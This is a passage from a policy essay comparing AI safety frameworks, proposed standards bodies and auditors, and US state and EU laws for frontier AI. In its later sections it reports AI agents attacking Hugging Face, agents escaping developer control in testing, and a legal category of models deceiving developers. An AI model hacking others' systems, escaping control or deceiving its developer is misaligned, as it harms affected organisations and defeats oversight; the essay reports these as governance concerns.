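Companies may also keep their safeguards relaxed after the reason for relaxing them is gone, because the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote don't require a company to restore its safeguards once the rival improves. If the rival fixes its model, people who want to misuse AI can turn to the five followers, so the total falls by much less than the rival's original 1%.

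Anthropic's 2026 version partly reverses the competitor clause. If a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed it. However, Anthropic need not delay a model while it catches up, and it has to learn about the safeguard first. A rival that publishes evidence of its safeguards could therefore raise Anthropic's standards as well as its own.

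### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute published its fourth index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They judged against absolute standards, chose their own weights for the indicators, and gave written reasons. The published scores are averages of their grades.

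| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

The index's ranking of the frameworks is plausible, but its reasons are more useful than its grades. It finds that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override their safety advisers. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

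The index has several weaknesses as a measure of how strict the frameworks are. Only four of its 37 indicators concern the frameworks. The overall grade also covers matters such as user privacy, watermarks and military work, so a company's grade can fall while its framework gets stricter. Two of the indicators on current harms are new, so the overall grades are harder to compare with the previous edition's. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could have good reasons to do neither and still protect the public well.

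The institute also keeps the individual grades confidential. An average of C could mean that all seven experts gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. Without knowing how much the experts disagreed, we can't tell whether the difference between OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 means anything.

The index's treatment of numerical limits shows how much its grades depend on judgement. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, yet it ranks Anthropic's framework far above xAI's, which still had numerical limits when the evidence was collected. The reason it gives is that xAI had no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. xAI had described its limits as criteria for deployment, so the experts presumably doubted that it applied them. They may well be right, but readers can't check this from the grades.

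The evidence also predates xAI's removal of its limits, Anthropic's July revision and OpenAI's September pause. The next edition should show whether the experts give more weight to what OpenAI did or to what its framework promises.

### Convergence, ratcheting up or watering down

Convergence is the clearest of the three outcomes. The largest companies' frameworks have nearly the same headings, and laws that require published frameworks will probably make other companies' frameworks similar. The substance is converging too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now all rely on reasoned arguments that a model is safe, and at each company, insiders normally decide whether the argument is good enough. New rules spread among arbitral institutions in a similar way. The institutions copied each other's articles more readily than they copied the ICC's costly review of awards.

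Safety standards have ratcheted up, but only to a limited extent. Companies have improved their reporting, security and filters against weapons requests, and they have contained their own models better after incidents. Most of these measures protect the company itself or let it release its models more or less on schedule. Only Anthropic has promised to match a rival's better safeguard, and no case yet shows that the promise changes what it does.

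Companies have weakened the promises that would be hardest to keep. Anthropic withdrew its general commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards, several companies can now cite a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to do less, and xAI removed the numbers that could have forced it to hold back a model. These changes make the frameworks least reliable when a safeguard isn't ready and a competitor is about to release a model. They don't prove that the companies' models have become more dangerous, since the safeguards in use have often improved at the same time.

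If frameworks remain the only constraint, we should expect them to become more alike and more detailed, with better everyday safeguards and fewer firm promises to stop. The best evidence against this forecast would be a company holding back a finished model for several months because its safety case failed, while a rival sold a comparable one.

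## Judge the standards bodies and auditors proposed for AI

An outside body could hold an AI company to promises that the company would drop if it wrote its own rules. How well this works depends partly on whether the company can choose its body. If there are several, the company can compare them, as trademark owners compare domain-name providers. If there is only one, the company can still try to influence it from the inside. The proposals for AI range from a market of licensed private regulators to one authority for the whole industry, and nearly all also rely on assessors to check compliance.

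### Several regulators in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed what they call regulatory markets in papers from 2019 and 2023. The government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or faster ways to reach the same outcomes, and the government can revoke the licence of one that fails.

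The idea works best where failures are common enough to count. For driverless cars, the government might set a maximum number of injuries per million miles. One regulator might require more simulated driving and another more human supervision, and the government could soon tell from the injury figures whether either method was too weak.

Disasters caused by the most capable AI models are too rare for the government to check whether companies are meeting a target for how often they happen. If it allowed each company a 1% yearly chance of causing one, it would need about 300 company-years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the companies were within the limit. Ten companies would take 30 years to accumulate that many. The government would have to set targets for test results or security drills instead, and those targets are much closer to ordinary rules.

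Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, argues that checking the private regulators' results would also duplicate their work, because the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), he says he would rather have one body that either does the audits itself or sets requirements for the audit process, which are easier to verify. His objection is fair about the work of developing tests but weaker about the work of running them, since the researchers in Gujarat had engineering colleges repeat only 20% of the pollution readings.

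In the earlier model of strictness, the AI company bears a fifth of the harm and prefers a strictness of 2. If a licence requires 6, competing regulators will all offer 6, because one that demands 8 will find no customers. Competition can still lower the cost of compliance. If a better method halved it, the total cost to everyone would fall from 29 to 24.5. But a regulator could also attract customers by quietly accepting 4 as if it were 6. The company would save 3, and the total cost would rise from 29 to 34. The possible gain and loss are about the same size, so the case for a regulatory market depends on how often the government would catch a lenient regulator.

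Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the White House, published a voluntary version in 2025, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies could choose whether to seek certification, which would protect them from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Ball's proposal includes several safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government would authorise only bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry, and would audit them regularly. If a body was negligent, for instance by ignoring a member's violations, the government could revoke its authorisation, and every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that admitted careless ones.

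Thomas points out that this pressure is weak in a body with few members, and Ball's plan would allow such bodies for specialised uses of AI. A company that is its body's only member has no peers to worry about. Thomas thinks a minimum membership would solve this but would effectively turn each body into an industry self-regulator. With about a dozen companies at the frontier and a minimum of five members, there could be only two bodies, so little competition would remain.

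Officials might hesitate to revoke a large body's authorisation, and the body would know this. If it had certified four of the five leading companies, revocation would punish at least three that may have done nothing wrong. Members would also have reason to report a rival's lapse to the body early, which is useful, but also to keep it from the government if the body had already failed to act.

California's SB 813, which was pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, is similar. A state commission would set standards for "independent verification organizations" and license them, and the organizations could give legal benefits to the AI companies they verified. Participation would again be voluntary. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme can't resolve the competition that leads AI companies to underinvest in safety, and that the commission would lack the companies' knowledge because they would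 have no direct role in setting standards. A critic of industry influence might see their exclusion as an advantage.

### FINRA and the case for a single body

The most popular model for a single AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities, whereas a company can choose which stock exchange to list on, and so which rules to follow. Fees from the industry fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

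Thomas describes how the SEC keeps control of FINRA. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A major rule change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. Members can appeal these penalties to FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

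Under Thomas's proposal for AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large AI company to join one self-regulator. He suggests the Frontier Model Forum, an association that every major US developer except xAI had already joined. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further tests before release. A developer that released the model anyway could be fined and have the model suspended, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

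A compulsory body removes two of the pressures that weaken voluntary frameworks. No company can leave for a more lenient body, and no member loses sales to another member that does less testing. Foreign developers could still gain an advantage unless the rules also covered the models they sell in the United States.

The members could still weaken the rules together. In 1994 two economists found that dealers on Nasdaq, a US stock market, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The gap between the buying and selling price therefore rarely fell below 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid $125 more than if the gap had been an eighth of a dollar. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

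An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. FINRA's budget comes to about $430,000 per firm, so it can offend one firm without risking much of its funding. If 12 AI companies shared a budget of $120 million equally, each would supply $10 million, or 8% of the total. Thomas would also give each company a seat on the board. With 12 company seats, the body would need 13 independent directors for a majority, and it might struggle to find 13 people who know the field well but have no ties to the companies. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, but argues that it also makes the members easier to watch, since a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers.

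### Hassabis's body, FARO and the Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a US-led standards body on the FINRA model. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would fund the body, which would vet their most capable models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. This last power is the most interesting because a company that pauses loses much less if its rivals pause too, which addresses the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its general promise to stop.

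Google, Hassabis's employer, had published a more detailed plan the month before, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, under a federal agency such as the Commerce Department. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. FARO would set standards for testing and security. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, though Google doesn't promise the independent directors a majority.

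Google compares FARO to private bodies that enforce binding rules under government supervision. FINRA fits that description, but Google also lists the American Medical Association, which US doctors don't have to join. It is also unclear how binding FARO's audits would be. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, describes them as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), so this is presumably what Google means. If so, a company that expected a bad result could decline the audit.

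Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises the plan for a different reason. Google wants a special regulator for national-security risks from the most advanced models, and would leave most other AI problems to existing law. By drawing that line, Google helps decide which harms receive special attention. Any specialised regulator needs such a line, but the critic has a point that the companies being regulated shouldn't draw it.

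By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the work the next day (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. The new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.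 Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

In October the government reopened the question of oversight. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of a White House task force on AI, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation (Daws 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). This could give the Standards Authority official backing or produce a second body with different members.

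FINRA is effective because a brokerage firm that leaves it has to stop trading. Without a law, an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. If the three founders shared the budget equally, one departure would also remove a third of it. The body could still be useful for incident reports and common tests, since each company benefits from learning about the others' failures. It would be much weaker when a standard required a founder to hold back a finished model.

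### Smaller developers and open models

A single body might write rules that only its largest members can afford. If compliance costs $20 million per model, that is 1% of the cost of a $2 billion model but 40% of the cost of a $50 million one. Smaller companies have reason to worry. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) note in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* that some competitors, including the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, have pushed back against the leading companies' calls for regulation.

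Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs keep few competitors out. The supervising agency could also reject a rule that protected incumbents, and smaller rivals could object during public comment before the rule took effect.

Thresholds for membership would also help. Google suggests starting with models whose training takes 10^26 calculations. Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments use a lower threshold of 10^25 but cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's test would exempt a start-up with a $50 million model. Both companies expect to move towards thresholds based on what a model can do, which could eventually cover small developers as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build.

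The reply is less convincing for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They can't screen what users ask or withdraw a model after release. A rule requiring both might be a modest burden for Anthropic, but it would effectively ban open release. The large companies don't all share the same interest. Google publishes some open models, and Pielemeier and colleagues report that it joined a statement in July endorsing them.

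A rule can fairly exclude a small company's open model if the model helps people make weapons, because such a model is dangerous whatever the size of its developer. A fairer rule would require the same result from every developer. For example, it might require that a model give novices no significant help with weapons, even after an attacker has spent $10,000 on getting past its safeguards. Developers of open models could try to meet that limit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and developers of closed models could try using filters.

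Thomas's reply also relies on a supervising agency and public comment, but the planned Standards Authority would have no government supervision. Its rules would do little harm to outsiders while they remained voluntary, though they could do a lot if large customers or government buyers began to require its approval.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on what their models can do and how the models behave, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company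 fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

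The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published five commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

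This is a real change for a company like Meta. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Zuckerberg's main statement on AI policy didn't mention external audits, and Meta has now agreed to hire an auditor within weeks. Outsiders can easily check whether it does.

The terms of the auditor's job are much less clear. Each company chooses its own auditor and almost certainly pays for the audit. None of the five commitments covers who can dismiss the auditor or when the auditor has to finish. The only standards with a deadline are the company's own, due a month after the auditor starts. A company could therefore choose an auditor first and then write standards it expects to pass.

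US law treats financial audits more strictly. Since 2002, it has required a committee of independent directors at each listed company to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and a separate public board inspects the audit firms. The accord has a similar committee, but as Mascellino describes it, the committee receives the auditor's reports and has no stated power to hire or dismiss anyone. If managers keep that power, an auditor that wants its contract renewed has to please the people whose work it checks.

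### Who should pick the assessor?

Google's proposal for FARO begins with what it calls procedural audits. Until common standards exist, each AI company would hire an auditor once a year to check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Later, auditors would check models against FARO's standards.

A procedural audit can catch a company that promised ten tests and ran eight, but the company can avoid a bad result by promising less. An auditor could have checked the numerical limits in xAI's old framework in an afternoon. The new one requires only that xAI find the risk acceptable, and an auditor could hardly ever show that xAI had failed to do so. If every company faced such audits, the one with the vaguest framework would be the least likely to fail.

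Google adds three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before the report became final, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. There is a good reason for each. Responding early gives a company the chance to fix faults, which is useful even if they never appear in the final report, and confidentiality keeps security weaknesses from thieves. Together, however, the protections would leave the public unable to tell a careful auditor from a careless one.

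Anthropic's June recommendations to governments go much further. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that asks least of them and gives the most generous assessment. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they reason in public, and could assign highly rated ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. They would see the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic presents licensing, random assignment and pooled funding as options, so a government could follow its advice and adopt none of them.

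In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June document. But the bill leaves out most of that document's proposals for choosing evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

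Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. The Commerce Department could never set such standards later. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, requires standards and licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors under Anthropic's bill to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim adds that the company suggested it would address some other problems in later proposals.

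The ban on fees that depend on the result leaves in place the main incentive, which is to keep the client. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points costs the evaluator an expected $1 million, twice its annual profit from the company. The fee for the report is the same either way, so the arrangement complies with the bill.

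If each company is randomly assigned one of five evaluators every year, an evaluator has a 20% chance of getting the same company next year, whatever it reports. But this works only if all five are good. Evaluators of frontier models need scarce expertise and enough security to protect what they see, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. If only two of the five were competent, random assignment would give a company a bad evaluator 60% of the time, while a conscientious company could choose a good one itself. This is a sound reason to rate evaluators before assigning them, and perhaps to begin random assignment with the riskiest models.

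### Certificates already on sale

AI companies can already buy certificates from private assessors. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, make people responsible for them, monitor the results and correct problems. ISO and IEC write the standard but issue no certificates. A company hires a certification firm, which audits it and can issue a certificate, normally for three years, with a shorter audit every year. National accreditation bodies check many of these firms, and since 2025 another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for firms that audit AI management.

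Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. The certificate is useful evidence that a company has a working process, but it doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. The company also defines the scope of the audit. A company with twenty AI products could seek a certificate that covers the management of only one, so a customer needs to read the scope as well as the name of the standard.

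AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. An auditor approved by the start-up checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make the agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months.

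These tests make AIUC-1 more informative than ISO/IEC 42001 about how a product behaves. But the standard is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, and it covers failures they already have most reason to prevent, such as leaked data or wrong answers to customers. The link to insurance is a partial safeguard, because claims on agents that had passed the tests would embarrass the company that wrote the standard. The company's incentives are mixed, though, because it also earns more when more businesses seek certificates.

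There appears to be no published evidence on whether companies shop for lenient certifiers of either standard. They could, because the customer picks and pays the auditor, and a refused certificate usually stays private. Accreditation bodies could investigate by asking certification firms which clients left them and when. If 5% of clients normally changed firms each year, but 25% did so after an auditor found a serious fault, shopping would be a likely explanation. The accreditation bodies could then check whether the new firm found the same fault.

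### Scoring the designs

The table scores each design from 0 to 2 on each of three questions. An answer scores 0 if it leaves control with the company under review or is still unsettled, 2 if it removes that control, and 1 if it falls in between. The last question is who can withdraw approval from a lax rule-maker or assessor.

| Design | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can withdraw approval? | Total |
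|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Company, from licensed regulators (1) | Company (0) | Government (2) | 3 |
| Ball's private bodies | Company, from authorised bodies (1) | Probably the company (0) | Government (2) | 3 |
| FINRA-style body (Hassabis, Thomas) | One body for all (2) | Members jointly (1) | Supervising agency (2) | 5 |
| FARO as rule-maker | One body for all (2) | Industry jointly (1) | Federal agency (2) | 5 |
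| FARO's first audits | Company (0) | Probably the company (0) | FARO (1) | 1 |
| Standards Authority | Each company, by joining or not (0) | Probably members jointly (1) | Unsettled (0) | 1 |
| White House accord | Company (0) | Probably the company (0) | Unsettled (0) | 0 |
| Anthropic's June proposals, with every option | Government, at random (2) | Common fund (1) | Government agency (2) | 5 |
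| Anthropic's leaked bill | Company, from self-certified evaluators (0) | Company (0) | Unsettled (0) | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company, usually from accredited firms (1) | Company (0) | Accreditation body (1) | 2 |
| AIUC-1 | Company, from approved auditors (1) | Company (0) | The standard's owner (1) | 2 |

Some of these scores are generous. Hassabis's body gets 5 points on the assumption that the government would make it compulsory and supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA. Regulatory markets would drop from 3 points to 1 if the government never revoked a licence, because they would then score 0 on the third question. The totals also don't measure how strict the rules are, and an independent body can still write weak ones.

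Google's plan gets 5 points for its rule-maker and 1 for its first auditors, so looking only at the rule-maker would miss the weaker auditors. The designs that are now on sale or have a start date all score 2 or less. Every design that scores 5 would need a law, or at least a government willing to make companies take part.

The six companies in the accord could improve their score on their own. Each could let its independent board committee choose the auditor, sign a three-year contract, and publish the reason if it ended the contract early. The company would still pay, but its managers could no longer quietly replace an auditor after a harsh report.

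## Choose what will hold AI standards up

Every design that keeps AI companies from choosing their own checkers requires a government to act. Until one does, a standard's strength depends on whatever else deters people from weakening it. In arbitration, that is mainly the courts. AI has six candidates for such a quality anchor, but none is yet enough on its own.

| Anchor | How it works | Who triggers it | What it catches | State in December 2026 | Closest check in arbitration |
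|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State framework laws | A company must publish and follow its own framework | Attorney general | Broken promises, false statements | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | Refusal to enforce an award if the arbitrators ignored the agreed procedure |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act sets broad duties and the Code details how to meet them | European Commission | Missing evaluations, poor security | Act binding, Code voluntary | Minimum rules at the seat |
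| Liability | A company pays for harm or deception | Injured people, attorneys general | Harm that someone can trace | State lawsuits pending | A losing party's challenge |
| Insurance | An insurer sets a price or refuses cover | Insurer | Frequent, measurable losses | New products for AI agents | The ICC's paid review of draft awards |
| Purchasing terms | A contract fixes the safeguards | Customer | Failures that hurt the customer | Private, extent unknown | Joint choice of rules |
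| Incident reporting | A company reports serious failures | The company itself | Failures that have already happened | Required in California, narrowly defined | Arbitrators' duty to disclose conflicts |

### California and New York enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of models used inside the company. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks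 or its compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The company can still weaken the framework whenever it likes. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders may learn of the change only once a model is on sale. The section sets no standard for the justification, so the company could apparently just say that a rival had stopped doing the same thing.

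The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of these duties, often word for word, including the freedom to change the framework. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file there. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

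Both states can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million every 13 minutes, so these fines will deter it mainly through bad publicity.

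The laws do give outsiders something to check. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accusation, which is not a court finding. The group needed no access to OpenAI to make it, because it only had to compare what the company had promised with what it had published.

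### Europe sets duties of its own

The EU AI Act comes closer to a legal floor, because a company can't rewrite the Act's duties as it can its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by a Washington think tank, lists four special duties for the most powerful models: evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. These duties start at 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can also apply them to smaller models.

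The duties are broad, so the Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. Both exceptions are sensible, but a company in a hurry has a reason to conclude that its new model qualifies for the first. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

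Europe's penalties can be much larger. From August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, or 400 times New York's highest single penalty. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the threat of a fine deters superficial evaluations only to the extent that regulators can distinguish them from careful ones.

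### Does the law raise the level?

CSIS compared six state bills, the EU Code, the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. All nine documents require or promise a published framework, a risk assessment and safeguards. What legislators dropped from the bills is more revealing. The table adds the cut in New York's fines, from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the late amendments that Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

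| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Became law in California and New York |
| Don't release a model whose risk is too high | Removed from New York's bill |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | In a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and in none of the newer bills CSIS examined |
| Hire an outside evaluator | Removed in California and New York, kept in Illinois |
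| Protect whistleblowers | Removed in New York, narrowed in California |
| Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Cut to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |

The provisions that survived are mostly things the leading companies already did. New York's act describes published frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law, SB 53, became weaker after the industry lobbied against it. CSIS thinks the final version then became a benchmark, and bills in other states moved towards it.

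So state law has mainly written existing practice into statute. That still raises standards for companies that lagged behind, and it legally requires companies to keep their promises for as long as those promises are in force. It also adds some duties that voluntary frameworks didn't contain. For example, a large developer must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

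Illinois is the best evidence that a state can go further. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it alongside California and New York as having enacted a frontier law, and CSIS reports that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation. The law also places obligations on the evaluators, who could face penalties for neglecting them. CSIS worries that this might deter small independent researchers, which is a fair concern because good evaluators are scarce.

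CSIS compared only texts, so its analysis can't show whether any company tests its models better because of these laws. Because Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence legislators, similarities between that proposal and the laws may reflect successful persuasion more than independent agreement. CSIS describes companies, officials and a small circle of experts shaping each other's texts, much as the same law firms comment on every institution's arbitration rules.

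A federal law could also replace the state ones. A draft from two members of Congress in June 2026 has the same core as the state laws and would override state laws on AI development for three years. If it passed without requiring evaluation, Illinois's stricter rule could disappear.

### What incident reports miss

Incident reports should reveal weak safeguards after a small failure, before a large one. SB 53 normally gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, with the same 24-hour limit for emergencies. The EU Code allows two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

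The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test, and California's law didn't cover it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. New York's definition of an incident may also exclude a break-in at another company that injures nobody. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

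Companies can also know about many more failures than they publish. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but anyone who judged the company's safeguards by its public list would have seen about a third of the cases.

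New York's reports won't solve this for the public, because the act exempts them from disclosure. The state's new office will publish anonymised totals from January 2028, so customers will learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them. A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a voluntary national reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's systems without permission, even if no one is hurt.

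### Nobody has lost yet

The American seller in the mining case knows it has lost as soon as it receives the award. With six million at stake, it has a strong incentive to look for a defect, and a court will hear its objection.

Suppose an AI company cuts a test for help with biological weapons from three weeks to three days. Nobody loses anything that day. Even if the cut doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 1%, there would still be a 90% chance of no disaster in the next ten years. The people who would be harmed don't know that it would be them. If the disaster happens, they will have a strong reason to object, but it will be too late to prevent the harm by restoring the test.

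This is the most important difference between the two fields, and copying arbitration's courts would not remove it. Nigeria uncovered P&ID's fraud because it owed $11 billion and had a strong reason to keep investigating. An AI standard needs somebody with a comparable reason to complain before any harm occurs.

An attorney general can fill that role, but has many other duties and may have few technical staff. Employees see the most, though Winshell reports that California's late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. A watchdog group can notice a missing document but not a badly run test. An inspector who repeats a random sample of tests, as in Gujarat, could notice both, and doesn't have to wait until someone is harmed.

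### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit, which no court has decided, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed.

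The suit fills part of the gap because no injured customer had to bring it. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights a community shares. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants.

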